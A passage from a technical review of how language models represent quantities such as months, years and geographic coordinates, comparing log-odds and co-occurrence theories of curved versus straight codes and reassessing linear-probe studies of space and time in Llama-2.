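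A linear probe recovers the cosine and sine of the month perfectly from this circle, but its best possible R² for predicting the month's number from 1 to 12 is 0.63. The R² is lower because the probe's predictions change smoothly from December to January, while the labels jump from 12 back to 1. The mediocre score comes from the choice of label, even though the model represents the months perfectly.

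**An absolute-distance kernel.** Now let the probability be proportional to exp(−|v − z|/b), which has a sharp peak and falls more slowly than a bell curve. For v1 later than v2, the log-odds are

(|v2 − z| − |v1 − z|)/b.

With b = 10, the log-odds of 1910 against 1900 are −1 for every z up to 1900, rise linearly to 1 at z = 1910, and stay at 1 for every later z. A context for 1950 therefore favours 1910 over 1900 exactly as much as a context for 1910 does, whereas with a bell curve the odds would keep increasing as z increased.

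Suppose there is one token per decade from 1900 to 1950. Among pairs of neighbouring tokens, only the log-odds of 1910 against 1900 change as z rises from 1900 to 1910, and only those of 1920 against 1910 change as z rises from 1910 to 1920. The contexts therefore follow a path of five straight segments, each in a new dimension. With one token per year over the same period, the path would need 50 dimensions.

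But the log-odds of 1950 against 1900 are the sum of the log-odds for the five neighbouring pairs between them, and they rise linearly from −5 at 1900 to 5 at 1950. The difference between the unembedding vectors for 1950 and 1900 is therefore a linear probe for z with an R² of 1 in this range, even though the path turns at every token. Outside the range, the probe's output is constant.

**A width that grows.** People and models may judge large quantities less precisely than small ones. Suppose σ is a tenth of z, so that the model is uncertain by about 1 when the quantity is 10 and by about 100 when it is 1,000. The terms in the logarithm that depend on the token become 100v/z and −50v²/z², so we can set

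f = (100/z, −50/z²) and g(v) = (v, v²).

For z = 10, 20 and 100, the contexts are at (10, −0.5), (5, −0.125) and (1, −0.005), which lie on a parabola instead of a line. Statisticians call this a curved exponential family because a single quantity traces a curve through a two-parameter space. A linear probe can recover 1/z exactly but can only approximate z.

The log-odds between two tokens no longer rise steadily with z either. The log-odds of 110 against 100 are −0.5 when z is 100 and 0 when it is 105. They peak at 2.4 when z is 210 and fall back to 0.9 when z is 1,000, because the bell curve widens as z grows and a gap of 10 between two tokens has less effect.

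Another way to make errors grow with size is to use a bell curve of fixed width on a logarithmic scale. The recipe then places contexts on a straight line at positions proportional to log z, which is a compressed code. Near 100, the two kernels are hard to tell apart. When z is 110, the log-odds of 110 against 100 are 0.41 under the first kernel and 0.45 under the second (with a width of 0.1 on the logarithmic scale). When z is 210, the log-odds of the same two values are 2.4 and 6.6. The choice between a curve and a compressed line therefore depends on the odds of values far from the most likely one.

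The width σ can also vary between contexts with the same z, as when one caption gives a more precise date than another. With years counted from 1900, let f = (z/σ², 1/σ²) and g(v) = (v, −v²/2). For 1900, f is (0, 0.01) if σ is 10 and (0, 0.04) if σ is 5. For 1910, it is (0.1, 0.01) and (0.4, 0.04) respectively. A linear probe that returns 1900 for both of the first two contexts must give the second number zero weight, so it cannot map both 0.1 and 0.4 to 1910. The year is the ratio of the two numbers, which no linear probe can compute. Even a perfectly trained final layer can therefore give an imperfect probe score if the texts vary in how precisely they date things.

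### Splitting the scale into thresholds

The other way to fit a scalar quantity into these theories is to split it into yes-or-no concepts, like the two latitude thresholds in the previous section. Ten thresholds ("later than 1900", "later than 1910" and so on up to 1990) divide the years from 1890 to 2000 into 11 bins, so only 11 of the 1,024 combinations of answers can occur. In general, m thresholds allow m + 1 of the 2ᵐ combinations.

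As with latitude, the thresholds can't be independent. Jiang and colleagues prove a result on perpendicular directions, but neighbouring thresholds meet neither of its conditions: every combination of the two concepts' values must have a positive probability, and no chain of dependencies can link the concepts.

Another problem is that Theorem 3 cannot show that the scale is straight. It derives parallel differences from matched log-odds by comparing several pairs of tokens that differ in the same concept. If each bin has one token, only the two bins on either side of 1910 differ in "later than 1910" and nothing else, so there is no second pair to compare them with. For the scale to be straight, the direction for the 1910 threshold has to be parallel to the direction for the 1920 threshold. These are different concepts, and the theory has no result that makes their directions parallel.

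If all ten directions are parallel and equally long, crossing each threshold moves the activation one step further in the same direction, so the bins lie on a straight line. If the directions are equally long but perpendicular to each other, the path turns at a right angle at every threshold, like the latitude path at Cairo. The straight-line distance from the first bin to the last is 10 steps in the parallel code and √10, or about 3.2, steps in the perpendicular one.

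A linear probe can't distinguish these codes. It measures the position along the line in the parallel code and adds up the ten coordinates in the perpendicular code. Either way it finds the right bin, and predicting the middle of that bin gives an error of at most five years. For dates spread evenly over the 110 years, R² is 0.992 in both cases.

Steering does distinguish the two codes. In the parallel code, adding one step to a context for 1935 produces a context for 1945. In the perpendicular code, a context for 1935 has already crossed the 1910 threshold, so adding the step for that threshold again would produce a point that no date occupies. The theory doesn't determine how the rest of the model would respond to that point.

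Statistics has standard models that assume the parallel case. In the ordered logit model, which Peter McCullagh was the first to consider, the log-odds that an answer lies above a threshold are

w · x − θₖ,

where x describes the case, w is the same for every threshold and θₖ is the position of threshold k. The assumption that w is shared goes by the name of proportional odds. It is an assumption about the data, and real data can violate it.

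A softmax doesn't quite compute an ordered logit, because "later than 1910" covers many tokens, and the logarithm of a sum of probabilities isn't a dot product. Under the bell curve with σ = 10, the log-odds of "later than 1910" are about 0 when the curve is centered at 1910, 1.7 at 1920, 3.8 at 1930 and 6.6 at 1940. The steps grow from 1.7 to 2.8, so even when the contexts lie on a straight line, the log-odds of a threshold are only roughly linear along it.

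A closer match is the polytomous Rasch model, which David Andrich derived in 1978 for rating scales. It applies the same formula to each category against the next, and in a softmax these log-odds are dot products. The bell curve over decades is a special case. The log-odds of 1910 against 1900 are 0.1 × (z − 1905), and those of 1920 against 1910 are 0.1 × (z − 1915), so the slope is the same and each threshold is the midpoint between the two decades. A straight-line code requires all neighbouring pairs to depend on the context through a single direction. Under the absolute-distance kernel, every neighbouring pair depends on its own direction, so the kernel does not meet this requirement.

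### When a number takes several tokens

The discussion so far has assumed that each year has its own token. Many models instead write numbers in pieces, often one digit at a time, so the probability of a year is the product of the probabilities of its digits. The softmax then compares digits, such as "5" and "0", and the meaning of that comparison depends on what the model has already written.

With the σ = 10 bell curve again, contexts for 1910 and 1940 both make "1" almost certain as the first digit. The probability of a year from 2000 onwards is about one in a billion for 1940 and far smaller for 1910. Distinguishing the two contexts at this position therefore does almost nothing to improve next-token prediction, although the difference matters two digits later.

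After "19", the model predicts the decade digit. The log-odds of "1" against "0" compare the total probability of 1910 to 1919 with that of 1900 to 1909. They are 0 at z = 1909.5 and rise very nearly linearly, by 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94 over the next three decades of z.

The last digit is more complicated. The log-odds of "5" against "0" are 0.05 × (z − 1902.5) after "190" and 0.05 × (z − 1912.5) after "191". Both must equal the dot product of f with the same difference, g(5) − g(0). The model therefore has to shift f by a fixed amount along this difference when the third digit changes, even if z stays the same. At this position, the final layer needs the distance from z to the start of the decade already written.

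The same difference between "5" and "0" also applies to the tens place, where it separates the 1950s from the 1900s. One more year in z changes the log-odds roughly nine times as much there as in the units place. A direction in the final layer can therefore represent different amounts of time at different positions, and pooling activations from all four digits would mix these amounts together. If a probe recovers the whole year before the first digit, the activations contain information that is hardly needed to predict that digit, and the derivation for single-token years doesn't explain why.

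### What the output leaves undetermined

The softmax constrains activations only along differences between unembedding vectors. Suppose the unembedding vectors of all the year tokens have the same value in some third coordinate. The value of f in that coordinate then adds the same amount to every year's logit and cancels from the odds between years. The context vectors could therefore curve through the third dimension as z rises, and the odds between years at each z would be the same as without the curve.

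The curve would still affect the odds of years against other tokens. Park and colleagues similarly criticize steering methods that rely only on log-odds, because keeping particular log-odds constant doesn't keep the probabilities constant. Other tokens can still gain or lose probability. In the photograph example, the years might share 90% of the probability in one context and 9% in another, with the rest going to words such as "the".

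Liu and colleagues assume that the vocabulary contains enough differences to span every dimension of f. They call this condition mild, which seems reasonable because Llama-2 7B has far more tokens than dimensions. The assumption rules out movements of f that change no odds, but it doesn't make the whole path straight, because the bell curve fixes only the odds between years. The odds of "war" against "railway" also vary with the date, and may rise and fall several times in a century. If f must also produce those odds, the full path will bend, and only its projection onto the year differences will stay straight.

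The constraint also varies in strength. Park and colleagues show that the effect of a small change in f depends on the covariance of the unembedding vectors, with each token weighted by its current probability. When one token has nearly all the probability, this covariance is close to zero in most directions. For example, if "father" and "uncle" are the only likely tokens in a context, a small move towards "mother" has almost no effect. Training therefore constrains a scalar code best in contexts where the model spreads probability over several values.

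*FishBack* extends this covariance to earlier layers by multiplying it on both sides by the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how the final activation responds to small changes in an earlier one. If the Jacobian were the same in every context, a straight line at the final layer would correspond to a straight line at the earlier layer, apart from movements that don't affect the output. But the layers in between are nonlinear, so the Jacobian changes with the context. A curved path at layer 16 could become a straight line by layer 32, and the log-odds would be the same as if the path had been straight at both layers.

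## Curves derived from co-occurrence statistics

The bell-curve argument assumes that a model often has to choose between values of a quantity, as it does when it completes a date. Models rarely have to choose between latitudes, yet probes recover latitude well. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on how often words appear near each other, which needs no pair of opposites. In this theory, the values of a quantity lie along a curve, and a linear probe can still recover the quantity from it.

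### From word counts to word vectors

The proofs concern word embeddings, an older and simpler kind of model in which each word has one fixed vector, whatever the context. Methods such as word2vec and GloVe learn these vectors only from how often two words occur within a few words of each other. A standard measure of this is pointwise mutual information (PMI),

PMI(i, j) = log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))],

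where P(i, j) is the probability of finding words i and j together, and P(i) P(j) is what that probability would be if the words were unrelated. If "January" and "February" occur together four times as often as chance, their PMI is log 4, or about 1.39.

If the context is a single word x, then log p(y | x) equals PMI(x, y) + log P(y). The log-odds of "ski" against "beach" in the context "January" are therefore the difference between two PMIs, plus a term that is the same for every month. So the co-occurrence theory starts from the same quantities as the log-odds theories, but it uses the whole table of word pairs and doesn't require choosing one pair to represent the concept.

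Karkada and colleagues use a close substitute for PMI that always stays between −2 and 2. For "January" and "February" it would be 1.2. These values form a table, M. Earlier work had shown that word2vec training approximately finds the vectors whose dot products best match M. The best-matching vectors can be computed from the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that multiplication by M only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Each eigenvector, multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, supplies one coordinate for every word. Vectors with 1,000 dimensions use the 1,000 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

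### Why the coordinates are waves

The main assumption is that the association between two words depends only on the distance between their values. For example, January and February should be as closely associated as June and July. The function C that gives the association at each distance is called the kernel.

Take the four seasons, and suppose that M contains 1 for a season with itself, 0.2 for neighbouring seasons and −0.2 for opposite ones. Multiply M by the list (1, 0, −1, 0) for winter, spring, summer and autumn, which is a cosine wave with one cycle per year. The result is (1.2, 0, −1.2, 0), the same wave times 1.2. The sine wave (0, 1, 0, −1) also returns multiplied by 1.2, and the faster wave (1, −1, 1, −1) returns multiplied by 0.4. After scaling, the coordinates are

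- winter: (0.77, 0, 0.32)
- spring: (0, 0.77, −0.32)
- summer: (−0.77, 0, 0.32)
- autumn: (0, −0.77, −0.32).

The first two coordinates trace a circle. The third rises and falls twice per revolution, which bends the circle into a saddle shape.

The same thing happens for any number of equally spaced values on a cycle. When M multiplies the wave cos(kx), the entry at position x is

Σ C(|s|) cos(k(x + s)) = Σ C(|s|) [cos(kx) cos(ks) − sin(kx) sin(ks)],

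where s runs over all the steps from x to the other values. Each step to the right has an equal step to the left, so the terms with sin(ks) cancel. What remains is cos(kx) multiplied by Σ C(|s|) cos(ks), which doesn't depend on x. The wave is therefore an eigenvector, and that sum is its eigenvalue. This is Proposition 1 of Karkada and colleagues, and it holds for any kernel.

The eigenvalue also shows why slow waves dominate. The kernel is largest at short distances, where a slow wave has hardly changed, so the terms of the sum add up. A fast wave has already turned negative at those distances, so its terms partly cancel. In Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found that the kernel for months and years is close to exp(−d/σ), where d is the distance and σ sets how quickly the association fades. With many closely spaced values, the eigenvalue is then

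2σ / (1 + σ²k²).

If the cycle has length 2 and σ is 0.5, the second wave has 32% of the variance of the first, and the third has 15%. A plot of the two largest components therefore shows a circle.

### Open ranges

Years don't repeat, so the argument about equal steps to the left and right fails near the ends of the range. For the exponential kernel, Karkada and colleagues turn the problem into a differential equation whose solutions are again sines and cosines. Conditions at the two ends determine the wavelengths. If the range runs from −1 to 1, the sine waves sin(kx) must satisfy tan k = −σk, so they don't fit into the range a whole number of times.

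If the years run from 1900 to 2020 and σ is 60 years, half the range, the first wave rises from about 1914 to 2006 and turns back slightly at both ends. The second is an arch, high in the middle and low at the ends. Together they form a horseshoe-shaped curve. The third and later waves add smaller bends, which Karkada and colleagues connect with the "ripples" that other researchers saw in a language model's count of the characters in a line. The first three waves account for 45%, 20% and 9% of the variance.

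Word vectors would lie on a straight line if PMI fell with the square of the distance, as −d²/2σ². Subtracting the row and column averages from the table would then leave xᵢxⱼ/σ², where xᵢ is the value of word i measured from the middle of the range. This table has only one eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue, so word vectors built from it lie on a straight line with equal steps. The logarithm of a bell curve has this form, which is why the bell curve over next tokens also gave a line. It requires the association to fall faster and faster as the distance grows, whereas the exponential kernel levels off. With the exponential kernel, words 300 years apart therefore end up little farther from each other than words 200 years apart. On a straight line they would be 1.5 times as far apart, so the path has to bend.

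### How a linear probe straightens the curve

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the waves. On a range from −1 to 1, the quantity itself is such a sum:

x = (2/π) [sin(πx) − ½ sin(2πx) + ⅓ sin(3πx) − …].

A probe with access to the first few waves can compute the first few terms, and its error comes from the missing ones. The cosines don't help, because they are symmetric about the middle of the range and x is not. Proposition 4 turns this into a bound. If slower waves have larger eigenvalues, the squared error falls roughly as r^(−1/D), where r is the number of components and D is the number of dimensions of the quantity (1 for dates, 2 for places on a map). For D = 1 and many values, the bound is

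ε² ≤ 12 / (π²(r − 1)),

where ε² is the squared error divided by the variance of the quantity, so that R² is 1 − ε².

With 21 components, the bound is 12/(9.87 × 20), or 0.061, which guarantees an R² of at least 0.94. The paper's appendix also gives the exact error, before the approximations that lead to the bound. The 21 components are the constant wave and ten sine–cosine pairs. For 121 values on a cycle, the exact error is 0.056, so the bound is fairly tight. Maps (D = 2) need many more components, since the bound with 21 is 0.32 and reducing it to 0.06 takes about 360.

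The proof covers only cycles, where the coordinate jumps from 1 back to −1 and smooth waves reproduce the jump poorly. An open range has no jump, so decoding should be easier. In the idealised example with σ equal to half the range, a probe on the first wave alone has an R² of 0.95, and a probe on the first five waves has an R² of 0.997.

Yet the points lie on a horseshoe with ripples. If we reverse the regression and predict the word vectors from the year, as Kutluozen and colleagues propose, R² is only 0.43. More than half of the variance is in bends that a straight line cannot follow. We should therefore expect a near-perfect probe score from this curved code, and the score gives no reason to prefer a straight line. The control tasks that Lee and colleagues describe, which check whether a probe is powerful enough to learn the task by itself, would not help either, because the years are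 in the vectors and the probe is only a weighted sum.

Kutluozen and colleagues prove that, for a single number, the reverse score can't exceed the first principal component's share of the variance, and they recommend comparing the score with that ceiling. In this example the ceiling is 0.45. The horseshoe's score is 96% of that, so the horseshoe looks almost as linear as possible. The comparison shows that the largest component follows the year closely, but it doesn't rule out bends in the other components.

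Testing a probe outside the years used to fit it is more informative. The first wave is almost straight near 1960, so a probe fitted there would predict nearby years well. For 2020, it would return about 1987, because the wave has flattened and turned back by then.

### Tests on Wikipedia and on language models

Karkada and colleagues built word vectors from 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The associations among months and among years depended mostly on how far apart they were. The vectors for years from 1700 to 2020 followed the predicted curves, except for kinks at the two world wars. So many articles discuss the war years that their associations differ from those of other years the same distance apart. The theory predicted the wavelengths and relative sizes of the waves, but usually not their absolute sizes. The simplest version of the theory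 assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but about half of the eigenvalues in the real table are negative.

To test decoding, they fitted probes to half of the years from 1900 on and evaluated them on the other half. As the number of components increased, the training error fell at about the predicted rate. With 60 components and 60 training years, the probe could fit the training years exactly, and the test error rose to a sharp peak, which ridge regression removed.

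They also took activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, using prompts such as "In the year 1776". The months lay on a circle and the years on an open curve. For the 48 contiguous US states, they set aside one component that responded to two-token names such as "New York". The largest remaining components varied slowly across the map, as the theory predicts. The theory doesn't predict that 1735, 1835 and 1935 would have similar activations, which they did because Gemma processes years digit by digit. The comparison with Gemma relies on plots, which show that the main shapes match but don't measure how much of the activation the theory explains.

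In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) found that the average association at each distance between months predicted the associations of individual month pairs with an R² of 0.87 in a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia. On the main circle formed by the word vectors, the median angle between neighbouring months was 31 degrees, against a predicted 30.

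### Months without month pairs

The theory so far suggests that months form a circle because month names occur together in a regular pattern. Karkada and colleagues tested this by setting every entry of M for a pair of months to zero, the value for unrelated words. In 1,000-dimensional vectors, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between month vectors came close to the deleted associations.

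Their explanation is that many ordinary words also have a season. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. In their model, the time of year t is a hidden variable, and each word i has its own peak time tᵢ:

P(i | t) = P(i) [1 + g(t − tᵢ)],

where g is largest at zero and averages to zero over the year. If words are otherwise independent, averaging over t gives a PMI that depends only on the time between the two peaks. Distance-only co-occurrence is then a consequence of the hidden variable and no longer a separate assumption.

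Suppose each seasonal word is 50% more common than average at its peak and 50% less common half a year away, following a cosine. Two words with the same peak then occur together 12.5% more often than chance. This association is weak, but the eigenvalue of the yearly wave grows with the number of words, from about 0.75 for 12 words to 62.5 for 1,000. Deleting the associations among the 12 months changes the eigenvalues of the larger table by at most about 0.75, so the yearly wave hardly changes, and the months get their positions from the other 988 words.

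In the idealised theory, vectors with one dimension for every word in the vocabulary would reproduce the zeros exactly, and the circle would disappear. Vectors with fewer dimensions keep only the strongest patterns, including the yearly wave.

Karkada and colleagues also built vectors from a table of just the 12 months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with the entries for pairs of months set to zero. The ten words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, were not. This is good evidence that the information about order comes from the months' associations with other words. But the experiment changed entries in the table without deleting any text. A sentence containing "January", "February" and "snow" still contributed to the association of each month with "snow", so removing such sentences would be a stricter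 test.

This explanation suits quantities that are seldom output as tokens. A city's latitude could enter its vector through words such as "snow", "monsoon" and "harbour", and through the names of nearby places, even if no text states the latitude. *World Properties without World Models* (2026), a study of probes on fixed word vectors, found that removing the directions of country names impaired coordinate decoding more than removing the directions of random words. In softmax terms, latitude affects the odds between many pairs of ordinary words, and no single pair has to represent latitude. Language models also start from a fixed vector for each token, so some of this information could be present at "Cairo" before the model predicts anything. This partly explains why probes find latitude at a position where the next token is "and" or a comma.

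An appendix to the paper adds binary attributes such as gender to the model of seasons. Each attribute gets a single direction, while the season gets a series of waves in a separate, perpendicular subspace. One table of co-occurrences can therefore produce both the curves and the straight directions of the log-odds theories. But like those theories, this result assumes that the attributes are independent of the season and of each other, and that the vocabulary contains every combination of values.

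### Distance along the curve

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* shows that distance along a curved path can faithfully reflect the distance between two values of a concept, even though straight-line distance understates it. The theory gives each value its own unit vector. It assumes that the vectors change continuously with the value and that, for nearby values, their cosine similarity is a smooth, decreasing function g of the squared distance d² between the values.

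For two vectors of length 1, the squared straight-line distance is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity. When d is small, the similarity is about 1 + g′(0)d², where g′(0) is negative, so the straight-line distance is about √(−2g′(0)) × d. Adding up many small steps gives the theorem:

length along the path = √(−2g′(0)) × length in the concept.

Suppose the similarity between two years is exp(−d²/800), where d is the number of years between them. Each year then adds 1/20 to the length of the path, so every decade has length 0.5 and a century has length 5. The straight-line distance between the century's first and last years is only about 1.41, because their similarity is nearly zero, so the path is heavily bent.

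The theorem doesn't determine which distance in the concept to use. In GPT-2, a logarithmic scale fitted years better than the calendar scale did. Requiring all vectors to have length 1 also rules out a straight line, because rescaling the points on a line to length 1 turns the line into an arc. The arc stays in a plane, so rescaling can't explain bends into further dimensions.

The paper suggests that those further bends are useful. An arc is enough if later layers only read the value itself. But a linear readout of a straight-line code can only rise or fall steadily with the year, so it can't peak in the 1940s. On a path with more bends, linear readouts can compute many more functions of the year. This may be one reason why language models keep such curves, but usefulness isn't needed to explain how the curves arise, because Karkada and colleagues' word vectors have the same bends without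 any later layers to use them.

The two theories also conflict on a technical point, because the exponential kernel has a sharp peak at distance zero and so isn't a smooth function of squared distance. If the similarity is exp(−d/20), one year corresponds to a straight-line distance of 0.31, and ten yearly steps add up to 3.1. In quarterly steps, the same decade has a length of 6.3, and finer steps would make it longer still. A model with a finite number of waves avoids this problem because their sum is smooth, but the path's length then depends on how many waves the model keeps, so it can't be compared directly between models.

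### From word vectors to activations

Karkada and colleagues prove their theorems only for fixed word vectors. To justify applying them to language models, they cite studies showing that these models learn pairwise word statistics before more complex ones, and they point to the similar shapes in Gemma. Storan and colleagues state that applying such theorems to activations rests on an empirical premise.

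Even for word vectors, co-occurrence doesn't completely determine the geometry. Many methods give each word one vector as a target and another as a context. The table M then fixes only the products of target and context vectors, so it determines the vectors only up to an invertible matrix, just as the softmax does. Such a matrix can't turn a curve into a straight line, but it could make the bends very small. Karkada and colleagues remove this freedom by assuming a particular starting point for training. Nobody has proved that training a language model removes it in the same way.

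The theory also doesn't explain how context changes the geometry. "May" is both a month and a common verb, so its word vector lies off the circle. When Karkada and colleagues gave the language model only the names of the months, "May" stayed off the circle in every layer. When they used the prompt "The month of the year is May", it moved towards its proper place over successive layers. A fixed vector can't change with context, so one for "Cairo" would have to combine the Egyptian capital with Cairo, Illinois.

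Storan and colleagues extended the theory from shifts along a scale to rotations and tested it on the night sky. Other researchers had found that large language models, when prompted about which celestial objects are close together, place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere. If the similarity of two objects depends only on the angle between them, the activations should contain a sphere and also finer patterns on it that correspond to faster waves. Five of the seven models they examined had these patterns in the predicted order. In Mistral Large 2 (123 billion parameters), the angle accounted for about half of the variation in similarity (R² of 0.49).

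But in the 17-million-word Wikipedia sample, sky position and co-occurrence were almost uncorrelated (0.01). Most uses of the names had nothing to do with the sky. Storan and colleagues found the relation in four of 24 astronomy books, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.45, and used those four to build word vectors that formed a rough sphere. Because they chose the books for having the relation, the experiment shows that some text contains the pattern, but not that a model's whole training text does. A language model seems able to pick out the relevant statistics when the prompt is about astronomy, and the theory has no mechanism for that.

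## Geographic coordinates

Much of the interest in scalar quantities inside language models began with Gurnee and Tegmark's study of places and dates, which used six sets of names. Three contain places: 39,585 around the world, 29,997 in the contiguous United States and 19,838 in New York City. The other three have dates attached: 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, 31,321 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and 28,389 New York Times headlines from 2010 to 2020.

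For each set, they fitted ridge probes to Llama-2 activations from 60% of the way through the layers. For comparison, they fitted a small neural network with 256 hidden units, which can also pick up nonlinear patterns. The table gives the R² scores on names left out of the fitting.

| Names | Linear probe, 7B model | Linear probe, 70B model | Nonlinear probe, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
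| US places | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

In the 70B model, the nonlinear probe improves on the linear probe's R² by at most 0.015. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as strong evidence that the model represents space and time linearly, or at least that they are linearly decodable. The result supports only linear decodability. On the idealised horseshoe of years in the previous section, a linear probe on five waves had an R² of 0.997, so a nonlinear probe could have gained almost nothing there either.

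Asking for the latitude and longitude before giving the place's name made little or no difference to the scores, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered them. Llama-2 therefore seems to retrieve a place's location when it processes the name, whether or not the prompt includes a request for it.

### A map made of countries

Gurnee and Tegmark themselves raise the main objection to these results, which is that the probe may only be adding up nearly perpendicular country directions, each weighted by its country's latitude.

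Suppose three countries are centred at 10, 40 and 60 degrees north, and each has one city 3 degrees north of its centre and one 3 degrees south. If the activations contain only the three country directions, the probe gives those directions weights of 10, 40 and 60 and is off by 3 degrees for every city. The squared errors add up to 54, against 2,587 for always guessing the average, so R² is about 0.98 even though the two cities in each country have identical activations.

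*World Properties without World Models* calculates that predicting each place's coordinates as the average for its country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. This is higher than any of the Llama-2 probes, so the probes' scores alone can't show that the model represents location more finely than by country.

If the objection is right and the latitude code consists of yes-or-no attributes, such as being in Egypt, the log-odds theories would not need to account for a scalar quantity here. Park and colleagues' extension to categories already covers such attributes.

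### Leaving out whole regions

A straight-line code and a set of country features lead to different predictions for a country left out of the probe's training data. Suppose we fit the probe in the example without the 60-degree country. That country's direction never occurs in the remaining data, so the probe gives it no weight and predicts 25 degrees, the average of the other four cities. If the activations followed a straight line, the probe would predict about 60.

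Gurnee and Tegmark left each country out of the fitting data in turn and measured the proximity error. For each place, this is the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to its true position than its own predicted position is. In the 70B model, the error averaged 0.071 when the country was included and 0.164 when it was left out.

Random predictions would give an error of 0.5, which is easy to beat. If places were spread evenly over a disc and the other predictions were accurate, putting every left-out place at the centre would give an error of about 0.29. The error for the left-out countries is lower than that, but the error for the left-out boroughs of New York is higher, at 0.433.

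Leaving out blocks of time raised the error much less. Leaving out a century increased the error for historical figures only from 0.115 to 0.119, and leaving out a decade increased it for songs, films and books from 0.105 to 0.122. Unrelated features for each century or decade can't explain these results.

When a country was left out of the data used to fit the probe, the predictions for it lay in roughly the right direction from the average of that data, but in the wrong place. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that the probe reads features the model has learned but memorises how to convert them into degrees.

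However, a hierarchy of yes-or-no features would produce the same pattern. Suppose the 40-degree and 60-degree countries share an extra direction for "temperate climate". A probe fitted without the 60-degree country has to fit a 30-degree difference between the other two, and it divides this equally among the three directions that distinguish them. It then predicts 30 degrees for the missing country, which is north of the average but far too close to it. Gurnee and Tegmark's test excludes only a code made entirely of unrelated countries, and they accept that they haven't ruled out such a hierarchy.

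*World Properties without World Models* repeats the test on Llama-2-7B, holding out whole continents. R² falls from 0.89 for both coordinates to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, which is worse than guessing the average. If the model used a single linear code for the whole world, the probe should still have worked on the missing continent. A hierarchy would explain the failure, because the probe was not trained on that continent's features, but so would a curved code, like the horseshoe of years.

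Gurnee and Tegmark also tested whether the probe was adding up separate latitude directions for different kinds of place, such as cities and lakes. Leaving out one kind at a time raised the error in the 70B model from 0.113 to 0.147, so the different kinds share most of the representation. The error rose more for the songs, films and books, from 0.159 to 0.271, so they share less.

A probe with up to 8,192 weights per coordinate can also memorise a lot, so Gurnee and Tegmark fitted probes to only the largest principal components of the activations. As they added components, the rank correlation rose much faster than R². A handful of large components therefore contains the rough order of places, and the probe did not need thousands of small ones to recover it. But features for broad regions could also be among the largest components, so this result doesn't resolve the country objection. The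 wave theory of Karkada and colleagues predicts the same pattern, with the rough order in the slowest waves and the finer detail in later ones.

### What fixed word vectors already contain

*World Properties without World Models* tests how well geographic coordinates can be predicted without a language model. It represents each place name by the average of its word vectors from GloVe, word2vec or fastText. On the same places, these averages give an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, compared with 0.88 for Llama-2-7B.

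Part of the gap comes from ambiguous names. Wikipedia2Vec, another method based on word associations, gives each Wikipedia article its own vector, so Cairo in Egypt and Cairo in Illinois have different vectors. For places with such a vector, R² rises to 0.79 for both coordinates, against 0.89 and 0.90 for Llama-2-7B. The median error is still much larger, at 2,448 km against 758 km for Llama-2-7B. For years of death, the article vectors score 0.80 and Llama-2-7B scores 0.82.

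The comparison also covers how well the probes order places within a country. With each country's average subtracted from both, the predicted and true latitudes have a correlation of 0.06 for GloVe, 0.20 for Pythia-2.8B (a smaller language model) and 0.35 for Llama-2-7B. For longitude, the figures are 0.05, 0.12 and 0.23. Replacing each of Llama-2-7B's latitude predictions with the average prediction for that country raises R² from 0.88 to 0.93, so most of the variation this probe adds within a country is noise.

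The same paper makes a similar but weaker argument about dates. No representation orders historical figures from the same century well, with correlations of at most 0.12. But Llama-2-7B has a median error of 95 years, so it could hardly order them better. A century is also just a rounded year, whereas a country is a category that the model could represent without representing latitude.

The paper tests which words matter by removing the directions of 68 country names, about 20 of 300 dimensions, from the GloVe vectors. This lowers R² for latitude by 0.095 from 0.47, while removing the directions of similar random words lowers it by 0.032. For longitude, the decreases are 0.091 and 0.055. Most of the decodable signal therefore remains without the country-name directions.

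For the language models, the paper removes everything in the activations that a linear function of the country label can predict. The R² of a new probe then falls to 0.01 or less. Almost any code would give this result, so it does not prove that the code consists of countries. The removal sets the average activation of every country to zero, so a linear probe can no longer place countries relative to each other. In the example with six cities, even a perfect straight-line code would keep only the 3-degree differences, and R² would fall to 0.02.

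The correlation within countries is more informative. After country features are removed from Llama-2-7B's activations, a new probe predicts the positions of places within their countries with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. These are higher than the original 0.35 and 0.23, presumably because the new probe is no longer also fitted to differences between countries. If the activations contained only country features, nothing would remain to decode, so Llama-2-7B must represent location more finely than by country. About 30% of the variation in latitude within countries is still linearly decodable.

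### The case for a map

People who believe that the model has a map can build on this last result. With a probe fitted only to places in the United States, Llama-2-7B has an R² of 0.80, which differences between countries cannot explain. *World Properties without World Models* does not analyse this dataset. The probe could be relying on differences between states instead, but leaving out a state raised the proximity error only from 0.144 to 0.192. The same model's R² is just 0.22 in New York City, so the map seems to lose detail somewhere between the scale of a state and that of a neighbourhood.

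They can also reply that finding a map in word vectors doesn't show that the language model lacks one. If nearby places occur with similar words, any system that learns from those words may arrange the places in a similar way. *World Properties without World Models* argues only that good decoding can't by itself distinguish a representation of the world from word associations, not that language models lack maps.

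Evidence that the model uses its location code would strengthen the case. Gurnee and Tegmark found individual neurons in Llama-2-7B whose activity follows location, and measured which predictions worsened most when they set a neuron to zero. The most affected predictions were mostly about tropical climates for one neuron, and for another, several were the word "Europe" after phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in". The model uses these neurons, but they look at least as much like features for regions as like coordinates.

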